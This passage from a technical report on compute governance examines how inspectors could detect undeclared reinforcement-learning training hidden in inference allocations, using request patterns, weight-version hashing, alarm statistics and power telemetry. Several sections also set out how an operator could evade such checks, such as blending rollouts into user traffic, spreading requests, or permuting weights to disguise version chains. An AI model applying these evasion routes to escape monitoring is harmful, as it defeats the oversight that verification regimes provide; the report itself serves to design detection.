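| Zhang and colleagues | production run | median 13,400 | 10% above 69,400 | 100,000 |
| *CTRL* | reasoning | median 8,519 | 19.1% cut off at the limit | 16,000 |
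| *RollPacker* | mathematics, code, judged answers | 75% below 755–1,100 | up to the limit | 16,000 |
| Hong and colleagues | automatically checked problems | median 47,583 | 5% above 130,815 | 128K, including the prompt |
| Hong and colleagues | human-preference training | median 7,344 | 5% above 24,447 | 128K, including the prompt |
| Hong and colleagues | agents, per request | median 148 | 5% above 1,612 | 128K, including the prompt |

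The length limit can also leave a trace, as in the *CTRL* experiment, where almost a fifth of the answers stopped at exactly the same length.

Machines generating rollouts can run at full capacity because nobody is waiting for any particular answer. Companies that serve users have to keep spare capacity so that replies stay fast during surges. In training, only the time to finish the whole batch matters, so larger batches are usually more efficient. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), doubling a batch from 128 to 256 prompts, with eight answers each, made rollout collection take only 1.53 times as long.

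In synchronous training, the load rises after each weight reload and falls as the shorter answers finish. In one workload that Qin and colleagues examined, waiting for the last few long answers took almost half of the rollout time.

The waves can vary in size during a run because many trainers discard groups in which every answer earned the same reward and generate more to replace them. In Zhang and colleagues' production run, the share of usable groups fell from 53 to 27 percent, so filling the same batch took about twice as many rollouts by the end. *ROSE* reports steps that needed up to 5.7 times the nominal batch size. An inspector therefore can't rely on every wave having the same number of requests.

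Rollout workers usually return token probabilities along with the text, and Li and colleagues also record which version of the model generated each token. An English token is about four characters long, so adding a four-byte number for each one would roughly double the size of the reply before compression.

Finally, each rollout needs a score. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for agents, the software sends tool calls to sandboxes and finished rollouts to a checking program or a judge model. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs and edit files. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs of coding agents. Each rollout started in a sandbox with the files for one task, and the agent's changes were then tested in a second sandbox with the same files. When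 two runs started together, requests for new sandboxes reached 132 in one second, compared with an average of 1.8.

### What user traffic looks like

The largest public record of user traffic, from Nixon and colleagues, covers 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on a commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Dividing total tokens by requests gives an average prompt of about 5,850 tokens and an average answer of about 410. The median answer shrank over the year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than a hundred. Traffic was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time, and lighter at night and on weekends.

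In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar daily cycle in 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the request rate on another company's system more than tripled between the quietest and busiest parts of a day. In the same trace, prompts longer than 32,000 tokens made up 4 to 8 percent of requests but contributed 32 to 54 percent of the input tokens.

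Within the daily cycle, requests often arrive in bursts. Researchers measure burstiness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 seconds have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6, so the coefficient is 1.5. Independent, random arrivals give a value of 1. Xiang and colleagues often found values above 1 for general-purpose models, probably in part because some customers submit many requests at once. A few customers can shape the overall pattern because they can send most of the requests. For one model, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90 percent of them.

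Synchronous rollouts would be even burstier. If 1,024 requests arrive a millisecond apart and the next wave comes ten minutes later, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests is about 32.

In a conversation, each new request normally repeats everything before it. In Xiang and colleagues' data for DeepSeek-R1, almost 10 percent of requests belonged to multi-turn conversations, and the gaps between turns were concentrated around 100 seconds. Programs send their next request much sooner. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, about half of the repeat requests from one user to one model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one. The prefix that a request shared with an earlier one usually covered either nearly the whole prompt or almost none of it.

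The table compares rollout batches with user traffic. The load figure for user traffic comes from *ROSE*, which replayed a day of production requests on eight chips. That figure may not represent a large company's whole fleet.

| Feature | Rollouts | User traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | usually 8–16 | usually one |
| Prompt length | median 156 tokens for checked problems, 37,757 for agents | mean about 5,850 tokens |
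| Answer length | thousands to tens of thousands of tokens for reasoning, median 148 for agents | mean about 410 tokens, longer for reasoning models |
| Arrivals | whole batch at once, or a new rollout whenever one finishes | daily cycle with bursts |
| Shared prefixes | within a group or one agent's task | mostly within one user's requests |
| Use of computing capacity | peaks near 80% in *RollPacker* | averages 18.9% in *ROSE* |
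| Token probabilities | usually returned | seldom needed |
| Sandboxes | bursts, few task types, separate grading | mainly for coding agents |

### Innocent jobs with the same features

High, steady load is the easiest feature of rollouts to attribute to other work. A company can fill quiet hours with bulk offline jobs, such as summarizing millions of documents, which, like rollouts, have no strict response-time target. An operator could also hide rollouts in the daily cycle of user traffic. *ROSE* runs them on serving chips with spare capacity and gives user requests priority when traffic rises, so the total load would look like that of a company with plenty of offline work.

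A long tail of answer lengths is also poor evidence of rollouts. *TAILROLL* reports that the 99th percentile was 11 times the median in a Microsoft serving trace, but only 1.6 times the median in rollouts on competition mathematics, where a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off the longest answers. A high median length is more informative, but it could also come from serving a reasoning model to mathematicians or programmers.

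Grouped answers are rarer in user traffic, although some services generate several answers to a question and choose the best or most common one. Model evaluations look even more like training. Li and colleagues averaged scores over 32 answers per question to reduce chance variation. For the 30 problems in an AIME competition, that makes 960 answers, about as many as the 1,024 in one batch of the multiplication experiment. The answers also go to a grader. Such an evaluation resembles a single training step, but a typical training run repeats the pattern dozens or hundreds of times a day.

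Synthetic data generation can last as long as a training run. An operator might generate eight answers to each of a million problems, keep the correct ones and later use them to train another model. This job would use the same groups and graders as reinforcement learning and keep the machines just as full. The data collection in Lu and colleagues' offline method is one such job. The two differ only in how the answers are used later, which can't be inferred from the batch shape.

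Of all user traffic, coding agent requests look most like agent rollouts. Hong and colleagues recorded about 70 requests per agent rollout, each with a long history to read and a short action to write. Nixon and colleagues found the same pattern of long prompts and short answers for MiniMax-M2.5, a model that customers use heavily for coding agents. Its users also came back faster than those of the two other models the study examined closely, and their requests often reused earlier text. The number of turns wouldn't reliably distinguish rollouts from user traffic, because rollouts vary widely. In *RollArt* (2025), production training tasks took either fewer than 5 turns or more than 10.

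Sandbox traffic might distinguish rollouts from user traffic, if an inspector can see it. Amazon's runs averaged 26,000 sandboxes each but used only 24 to 88 sets of task files, or roughly 300 to 1,100 sandboxes per task. Ordinary programmers work on their own projects and would rarely start from the same files hundreds of times. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which developers normally use for evaluation, but an evaluation with 16 attempts per task would need only 32 sandboxes for each, including those for grading. However, the sandboxes may be in a different building from the chips, and an operator with many more tasks could repeat each one less often.

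### Asynchronous training smooths the waves

In asynchronous systems, the engine starts a new rollout whenever an old one finishes, so rollouts don't all start together and requests arrive at about the rate at which answers finish. With a thousand rollouts of irregular length in progress, the gaps between arrivals would be nearly random, and their coefficient of variation would fall from about 32 to near 1. Xiang and colleagues measured values close to or below 1 for DeepSeek-R1's users, so this test could not distinguish asynchronous rollouts from user traffic.

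DORA, the system from Hu and colleagues, adds new prompts to fill idle places, and its machines don't all switch to a new version of the model at the same time. The whole cluster therefore never stops work at once for a reload.

Some asynchronous systems are less smooth. In the *TAILROLL* tests, the share of machine time spent idle within a rollout period rose from 17 percent in synchronous training to 22 percent with a lag of one step and 27 percent with a lag of two. The software assigned requests to the machines in turn and never reassigned them, so some machines had long queues while others ran out of work. Amazon's trainer is also asynchronous, yet one of its runs started 64 rollouts within a second. Bursts can therefore still reveal some systems, but an operator could avoid them by spreading out the requests, with little downside.

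### Single-rollout training removes the groups

Hou, Li and colleagues developed SAO, a method that needs only one answer per prompt, because groups of answers work poorly with asynchronous training (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, July 2026). The first answers in a group have to wait for the slowest one, and they become outdated as the trainer keeps changing the model. With SAO, each answer can go to the trainer as soon as it is complete.

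Without a group, the trainer needs another way to judge whether an answer was better than expected. SAO uses a second model, the value model, to predict the reward. In the simplest case, the advantage is

A = R − V

where R is the actual reward and V is the prediction. If the value model expects a 25 percent chance of success on "What is 27 × 14?" and the single answer is correct, the advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A wrong answer would have an advantage of −0.25. The full method makes a prediction at each token, and for agents it skips the text that comes from tools, because the policy didn't write it.

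If the value model predicts poorly, the trainer will reward the wrong behaviour, so Hou and colleagues trained it on a large amount of data beforehand and updated it twice for every policy update. The value model adds work for the trainer but makes the requests to the rollout workers simpler. Their batches contained 128 prompts with one answer each, compared with 16 prompts with eight answers each for GRPO.

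With a 30-billion-weight model, SAO solved 29.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while GRPO with the same correction for old rollouts solved 27.0 percent. On the 2025 AIME, the scores were 97.3 and 93.5 percent. Training remained stable for about a thousand steps. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights, also used SAO for its agent training. An inspector therefore can't assume that a cluster without grouped prompts is free of reinforcement learning.

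Prompts may still repeat over a longer period, because many training runs go through the same collection of problems several times. One method that Hou and colleagues tested for comparison estimates the expected reward from the last eight answers to the same prompt, which works only if prompts recur. Comparing prompts over days could reveal this repetition, but checking for identical requests at the same moment would miss it. An operator with a large enough collection, however, would never need to reuse a problem.

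### Which features remain useful

No single traffic feature reliably identifies rollouts, because each is either shared by harmless workloads or can disappear when training methods change. Waves of requests are useful mainly for detecting synchronous training, where each wave ends with a weight reload. Evaluations and bulk jobs also slow down as their last answers finish, but they don't normally continue with a new version of the model every few minutes. Waves and reloads together are therefore much stronger evidence than either alone, although the reloads contribute most of it.

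Recorded token probabilities remain a feature of rollout batches under both changes in the training method. SAO depends on the values that the rollout workers record, because an asynchronous trainer would otherwise have to keep many old versions of the model to recalculate them. If an operator reloads weights only a few times per run, the trainer can instead keep the one old version that generated the rollouts and recalculate the probabilities itself, with some extra computing. Offline training without importance ratios doesn't need the probabilities at all. This feature is therefore least reliable when reloads are rare.

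Repeated prompts can reveal training that rarely reloads weights. Mu-GRPO, OAPL and Lu and colleagues' offline method need at most a few reloads, but all three generate several answers to each problem. SAO generates only one answer per problem, but Hou and colleagues designed it for systems in which the model may change several times during one rollout. None of these experiments combines single answers with very long intervals between reloads. Until someone shows that the combination works, an operator who avoids either repeated prompts or frequent reloads will probably show the other sign.

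The engine's ordinary statistics are not enough to find the groups. *What Broke & Why* explains that when identical prompts arrive in one request, the engine already processes them together, so the prefix cache records almost no additional saving. *psRL* (2026) confirms that shared text is concentrated within groups and limited between them, so average sharing across a cluster may look modest. An inspector would need to count identical prompts, which is possible with hashes but requires access to the software that receives the requests.

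Even then, many repeated prompts would show only that the allocation may be producing rollouts, evaluation answers or synthetic data. The studies above measured workloads to make them faster, so they don't give a false alarm rate for telling these jobs apart. An inspector could reasonably use repeated prompts to decide which allocations to examine first, and ask the operator which benchmark or dataset the prompts came from.

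## How often does ordinary serving change its weights?

Ordinary serving machines can load weights as often as rollout workers do, and in some shared pools far more often. Most of these loads restore a version the machines have already run. Two studies that monitored public services from outside suggest that the model behind such a service changes only about one to two and a half times a year. The main exceptions are products that retrain their model on user interactions and replace it every few hours. An inspector can therefore learn more by comparing each version with earlier ones than by counting reloads.

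### Machines that start, sleep and restart

A serving machine has to load its model every time it starts. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) lists four common causes of these starts. A provider may activate a rarely used model when a request for it arrives, add machines during a burst of requests, restart machines after a crash, or change the weights or settings of a service. Only a change of weights introduces a new version of the model. In the paper's measurements, start-up took about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights and about 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion.

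Most of the startup time goes into preparing the software. In one test in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), loading the weights of a 7-billion-weight model took only 6.9 of 74.3 seconds. A rollout worker skips most of this preparation when it reloads weights because its program keeps running. A record of program restarts could therefore help an inspector rule out many loads that come from ordinary serving, but some newer serving systems also keep their programs running.

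ModelLess, from the Chinese company Ant Group, is one of these systems. When a model has received no requests for a set time, the system clears its weights from the chips, keeps a copy in the server's main memory and frees the chips for other work. The next request wakes the model, which takes about 4 seconds for GLM-5.2 on eight chips, compared with more than four minutes for a full start. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models would wake by replaying a week of real requests to rarely used models on 1,100 chips.

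| Idle time before sleep | Share of chip time asleep | Wake-ups per chip per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 194 |
| 1 minute | 47.8% | 99 |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 2.8 |

With an idle time of one minute, a chip would reload its usual model 99 times a day, almost exactly the rate of the DORA training system. If another model used the chip in every gap, the chip's weights would change twice as often. Whether the chip exceeded a threshold of ten reloads a day would depend on the idle time the operator chose. But each reload restores the same version of the model, and the data comes from inside the server, so a meter on the allocation's outer connection would not register it.

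Services with heavier traffic also add and remove copies of a model as demand changes. *SageServe* (2025) describes software that forecasts demand in three regions and adjusts the number of copies in advance. On a week of production requests, the software reduced the overhead of this scaling by 80 percent. Operators therefore have a financial reason to avoid loading weights unnecessarily, but faster loading makes each load cheaper and encourages them to switch models more often.

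### Pools with many models

Cloud companies often let many models share one pool of chips. *ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which customers upload their models and the platform loads each one onto free chips when a request arrives. Downloading 130 gigabytes of weights takes at least 26 seconds at 5 gigabytes per second, so ServerlessLLM stores copies on the servers themselves. A server with eight chips can have 64 terabytes of fast disk space, enough for almost 500 models of that size. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* reports that, on a later production trace, the weights were not in main memory for 20 to 46 percent of ServerlessLLM's loads and had to come from slower storage.

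Alibaba's platform has an especially long list of rarely used models. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Aegaeon* that 94 percent of its 779 models received only 1.35 percent of requests but occupied 17.7 percent of the chips. Their system, also called Aegaeon, switches between models in the middle of answers, running each for at most four seconds at a time. Users don't notice the interruption because each model generates text faster than they need it, and a buffer of this text covers the gap.

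In the paper's worked example, three models take three-second turns, and each switch takes one second. A full round lasts 12 seconds, so a chip that continued like this all day would load weights 21,600 times, nearly three times the fastest rate calculated for any of the published training set-ups. Alibaba's production system served 47 models on 213 chips instead of 1,192. Each model received a request every 27 seconds on average, so the chips probably switched much less often than in the example.

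A list of 47 hashes would still cover all of those switches, as long as nobody updated a model. Traffic affects how many loads occur in a pool, but the number of different versions depends on how many models customers have uploaded.

### Adapters for individual customers

A company that adapts one model to many customers can keep the original weights on the chips and load a small LoRA adapter for each customer. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes serving systems that support thousands of adapters at once and keep the popular ones in chip memory. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) examines a week of traffic at an unnamed company. Each server held some of the adapters, and a few adapters received most of the requests. Demand for most of them changed gradually, but demand for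 one surged.

When demand shifts, a server may drop one adapter and load another. These loads are about as small as a sparse update, so their size would not distinguish them from training. The resulting models are also closely related, since they share all their original weights. However, a customer's adapter is normally unchanged when the server loads it again, whereas a training run should need to reload an old version only to recover from a failure.

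### Releases and unannounced changes

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months to find out how often providers change a model without saying so. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the answer. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the next 24.

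They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 for Fireworks and 1.9 for Lambda, another cloud provider. They found none for OpenAI in a combined 6.9 years. AReaL's 32-billion-weight training run reloaded its weights 46 times a day, about 20,000 times the average endpoint's rate.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the 37 changes may not have involved the weights, because new software or different chips can also shift the probabilities. The test was also based on jumps that were large compared with the endpoint's own past fluctuations, so the figure describes occasional, abrupt changes. If a provider changed a model slightly every few hours, those changes could be counted as normal variation.

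*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate. It used prompts on which two first tokens were almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model would change which was more likely. Daily checks of 53 inexpensive endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes in eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The test counted a change only if the answers were steady for at least four days before and after it, so it too would miss a model that changed continually.

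These rates are per model, so a pool of 47 models would receive a new version about every nine days at the lower rate and every three days at the higher one. An inspector would have to count new versions separately for each model, or large pools would trigger alarms just because of their size.

### Products that learn from their users

Cursor's programming tool includes a feature called Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains the model on users' responses. Each suggestion serves as a rollout, and the user provides the reward by accepting or rejecting it. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward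 for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should learn to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

Cursor deploys each new version before collecting more data, because the policy gradient has to be computed from the current model's suggestions. Deploying a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If these cycles run back to back around the clock, Cursor deploys 12 to 16 new versions a day. Cursor says most other providers release a new model only every few months. The Tab model trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them 28 percent more often.

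In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for its coding agent, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor says that in each cycle it collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. It then deploys the new version unless the tests show it is noticeably worse. A cycle takes about five hours, which allows up to 4.8 versions a day. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

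A threshold of ten new versions a day would flag Tab at its full pace but not Composer. A lower threshold wouldn't separate Composer from secret training, because AReaL's 32-billion-weight run would need only about six reloads a day if it reloaded after every eighth step. Request patterns don't help either, since the rollouts are real user traffic.

Other products may follow. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the open-source reinforcement learning project RLinf, describes a growing number of agents that companies personalize with this method. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, so one allocation could eventually hold many models that change several times a day.

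In these products, serving and training are the same activity, so an agreement has to specify whether compute allocated to inference may be used for both. The MIRI treaty's definition of a training run would cover these products, because their answers to users help optimize the model. A ban on live retraining would be clear, but it would also outlaw a useful commercial service. If the agreement simply allowed live retraining, an operator could present almost any reinforcement learning run as product improvement.

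An agreement could instead treat live retraining as licensed training. The operator would declare the product in advance, register every version and stay within a limit on total training compute. Limiting the number of releases would be less effective. With one release a week, the trainer would have to use rollouts up to a week old, which Jackson and colleagues expect to make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimizing some behaviours. But an operator training in secret could use a method that needs few reloads, such as Mu-GRPO or OAPL, so the limit might hurt the legitimate product more than the secret run.

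### Rollouts on serving machines

Rollouts can also share chips with a service whose own model never changes. *ROSE*, by researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, puts a second model for rollouts on the serving chips. In tests that replayed a day of user requests, its system borrowed up to 64 serving chips from a separate cluster. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of chips, and user response times stayed within their limits.

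The serving chips get new weights from relay machines, which they contact when they are ready. The system sends only the changed values, so a transfer takes less than 20 seconds even at 20 gigabits per second. This is the rollout-only case in a working commercial service. Operators have a good reason to adopt it because the rollouts use capacity they already pay for.

An inspector who hashed only the model that serves users would find the same weights every time. The rollout model might not be on the chip during a check. When that model is idle, the system removes its weights and leaves at most 2 gigabytes of working data in chip memory. The system can load a 32-billion-weight model again within five seconds. Inspectors would have to check every model that runs on a chip each time it loads, since checks on a fixed schedule could miss the rollout model.

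ModelLess also offers rollouts. A trainer sends new weights to the rollout machines at every training step, and extra machines can copy them from machines that already have them. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested this part of the system end to end. Within an hour, the same chip in such a pool could wake a customer's model, run a batch job with another model and generate rollouts with the latest version of a third.

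### Comparing each version with earlier ones

To tell these activities apart, an inspector could check at every load whether the hash has appeared before. If it has, the operator is restarting a model or switching back to one. If the hash is new, the inspector could compare the weights with earlier models of the same shape and calculate

d = (number of BF16 values that differ from the closest earlier version) / (total number of values)

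The comparison has to include all earlier versions. Otherwise, an operator could load an unrelated model between two training versions to hide the connection.

| Activity | Hash after the first load | Difference d for a new version | New versions of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting, waking or adding machines | same | – | none |
| Switching between models in a pool | returns to earlier ones | near 1 if unrelated | none |
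| Switching between customers' adapters | returns to earlier ones | 0 in the original weights | when a customer retrains |
| Ordinary releases | new | varies | about 0.9–2.4 a year |
| Live retraining at Cursor | new | probably small | up to about 5–16 a day |
| Conventional reinforcement learning | new | usually under 0.02 | dozens to hundreds a day |

The inspector could estimate d from a sample of the weights. Among 10,000 randomly chosen values, two consecutive training versions would differ in about 60 to 200, because most small changes disappear in rounding. Two unrelated models would differ in almost all of them. The sample takes up only 20 kilobytes per version, so the inspector could keep one for every version an allocation has loaded.

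A long chain of new, nearly identical versions is the most specific sign of training among these patterns. Restarts and pool switching only reload stored versions, and an unrelated model doesn't closely match any earlier version. Someone has to keep changing the weights to produce a new version every few minutes that differs from the last in 1 percent of its values.

The order of the versions can also help distinguish a training run from ordinary serving. In a training run, each version starts from the one before, so the difference between two versions generally grows with the number of steps between them. Ten customers might instead each have a slightly modified copy of the same model. Those copies would all be close to the original, but there is no reason for the fifth to be closer to the fourth than to the first.

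Some innocent updates also produce chains. A company may release several corrections in a row, each made with a little extra training. It may retrain a model every night on new documents, or use an inference allocation to test successive versions from a licensed training run elsewhere. Such tests could load dozens of versions in a day, in the same order and with the same small differences as those a rollout worker loads. The operator could explain them by naming the licensed run, and the inspector could compare the hashes with those of the versions registered for that run.

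The comparison works less well for training methods that rarely reload weights. Training on one fixed set of rollouts produces no chain of new versions. Mu-GRPO's three new versions were 1,024 optimizer steps apart, so they would probably differ in more than 2 percent of their values. Three new versions of one model in a month would still be unusual in ordinary serving. If ordinary changes happened independently at 0.86 a year, the chance would be about 1 in 17,000 for any given month. At 2.4 a year, it would be about 1 in 900. The true chance is probably higher because real changes tend to cluster, for example when a provider corrects a faulty update.

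An operator could also disguise the chain by rearranging the model's internal units before each load, which moves many weights to new positions without changing how the model behaves. Successive versions would then look like unrelated models in a value-by-value comparison. But an allocation that kept loading new models and never returned to an old one would not resemble an ordinary pool either.

### How much an alarm is worth

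If p is the share of allocations that run reinforcement learning, D the detection rate of a test and F its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose an inspector monitors 10,000 allocations and 100 of them (1 percent) run reinforcement learning. With D at 95 percent and F at 5 percent, the test would flag 95 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16 percent of the flagged allocations would be running reinforcement learning.

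Counting every weight load would probably be worse than this. If a fifth of the ordinary allocations were shared pools that exceeded the threshold, they alone would cause 1,980 false alarms, and fewer than 5 percent of the flagged allocations would be running reinforcement learning. Counting only new versions of each model would remove nearly all of those false alarms.

A second test with the same accuracy would eliminate most false alarms if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 guilty allocations already flagged, but only about 25 of the 495 false alarms. Guilty allocations would make up 78 percent of those flagged by both tests, up from 16 percent with the first test alone, though the number of missed training runs would rise from 5 to 10.

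Many pairs of tests are not independent. A restart increases both the number of loads and the amount of data they move, so a test of one adds little to a test of the other. A test for repeated prompts is a better complement to a test for a version chain, because a restart or a model update doesn't make users send the same prompt many times. Both tests could still wrongly flag an allocation that evaluates successive versions of a model, since the operator would give each version the same problems.

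Live retraining causes a similar problem for a pair of tests that count new versions and measure how closely they resemble each other. Suppose 99 of the 495 false alarms come from products that retrain live and trigger both tests, while the second test flags 5 percent of the other 396. Both tests would then flag about 90 guilty allocations and 119 innocent ones, so 43 percent of the alarms would be correct. If the agreement required operators to declare live retraining in advance, the inspector could check those 99 allocations separately, and 82 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

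## What can be measured without reading the workload?

An inspector can measure how busy the chips are, how much power they draw, how much data reaches them and whether their weights have changed without reading any user's text. In published tests, such measurements distinguished undisguised training from other work with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. But none of these tests included reinforcement learning rollouts as a category, and the clearest signs of training, such as the optimizer step, occur on the trainer, not the rollout workers. The results therefore apply mainly to allocations that contain the trainer.

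### Early proposals

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would later compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's records of its training runs. The proposal was meant to detect large undeclared runs, but the same log would reveal weight reloads, because snapshots from a machine that serves one fixed model should all be identical.

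A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud companies could probably tell large-scale training from inference using data they already had. In interviews, six providers said they often collected figures on chip use and on traffic between machines to improve their services. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular communication between machines and little traffic to the internet.

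Reinforcement learning fits this description poorly, because it can run on a few dozen chips with an uneven load and no traffic between rollout workers. Heim and colleagues classified it separately, as enhancement of a trained model, and their favourable assessment covered only large-scale pretraining and inference.

They also cited a classifier that had reached 95 percent accuracy on data from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, but *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelled jobs in that dataset as training jobs. The challenge was to use 60 seconds of chip measurements to identify which of 26 neural networks a job was training, and the paper's best classifier was right 93 percent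 of the time. Chip measurements therefore contain a lot of information about the workload, but this dataset can't show whether they separate training from inference.

### What each instrument could show

| Instrument | Who holds the data | Possible signs | Timing | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and scheduling records | cloud provider | number of chips, hours of use, restarts | seconds to months | customer's identity and spending |
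| Network counters | provider, or inspector with a separate meter | weight reloads, gradient exchange | a second or less | volume and timing of user traffic |
| Storage reads | storage provider | repeated downloads of weights | each read | file sizes and release dates |
| Utilization and memory counters | software on the machine | waves of work, the trainer's extra memory, transfers to the chip | about a second | how busy the service is |
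| Current probe on a chip | inspector | separate phases of a computation | under a millisecond | possibly the model's design |
| Power meter for a building | inspector | regular training cycles, waves of work | half a second | activity of the whole site |
| Periodic hashes | operator, or a trusted device in the machine | any change in the weights | each check | when the operator changes the model |

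Billing records are hard for a customer to falsify, and they give an upper limit on the computing available for a training run. They don't show whether the chips were used for rollouts or serving, because both keep the chips occupied. Scheduling records are more useful because they log restarts, which can explain some weight transfers.

Network counters need to log at short intervals to register sparse updates. The live PULSE deployment averaged 0.3 megabytes per second, which could be too little to notice in a day's user traffic. But each 108-megabyte update would arrive in about a tenth of a second over a ten-gigabit connection at full speed. A counter that logged every second would then record regular spikes, although a slow background transfer would be less distinct.

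Storage logs would show weight reloads in a system like Composer 2's, which distributed weights through shared cloud storage, but they would not show weights broadcast directly from the trainer to the rollout workers.

Counters on the chip can measure data arriving from the rest of the machine. At 50 gigabytes per second, a full reload of a 7-billion-weight model would take 0.28 seconds, but a 140-megabyte update would take 3 milliseconds. If the counter shows the current rate and the inspector reads it once a second, the smaller update would usually fall between readings. A running total of bytes would still capture it. Either kind of counter would also register the transfer when the server wakes a sleeping model from main memory.

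Periodic hashes answer the question most directly, but the model has to be on the chip at the time of the check. If a rollout model occupies the chip for a share f of the time, n checks at random moments all miss it with probability

(1 − f)^n

With f = 10 percent, ten checks would miss the model 35 percent of the time and thirty checks 4 percent of the time. One successful check is enough to find an undeclared model, but the inspector would have to catch two different versions to show that the weights were changing. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud providers can't normally inspect a customer's code or data. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that can prove what it is running, might supply the hash without revealing anything else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this against a well-resourced state.

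Even simple measurements can expose secrets. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) cite earlier attacks that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Their own probe took 10 million readings per second, but keeping only one in 256 hardly affected the classification of workloads. An inspector could therefore record much less, which might reduce the risk of a leak.

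### Experiments on telemetry and power

When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no published study had measured how often methods that detect training from power use raised false alarms. Several experiments have since reported error rates for power and related signals.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfers. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It detected training with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of non-training samples. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so if those errors were spread evenly, a chip that only served users would be wrongly flagged about 88 times a day. An inspector would have to combine results from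 many windows before raising an alarm.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The optimizer step was the most recognizable part of training. It spends most of its time moving data through memory, so the chip draws less power than during the rest of the training step. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer step.

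Instead of learning what training looks like, an inspector can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small model of 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The software gave each five-second window a score s for how unusual it was, and flagged it if

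s > τ

where τ is the score that 95 percent of windows in a separate recording of declared work did not exceed. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows were flagged. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false alarm rate is less certain than it looks, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated text for only 0.475 hours. Even with no alarms in that time, the true rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 per hour at 95 percent confidence. The recordings also varied from day to day. With a short reference recording from one session, the test flagged 29 percent of the text generation from other days.

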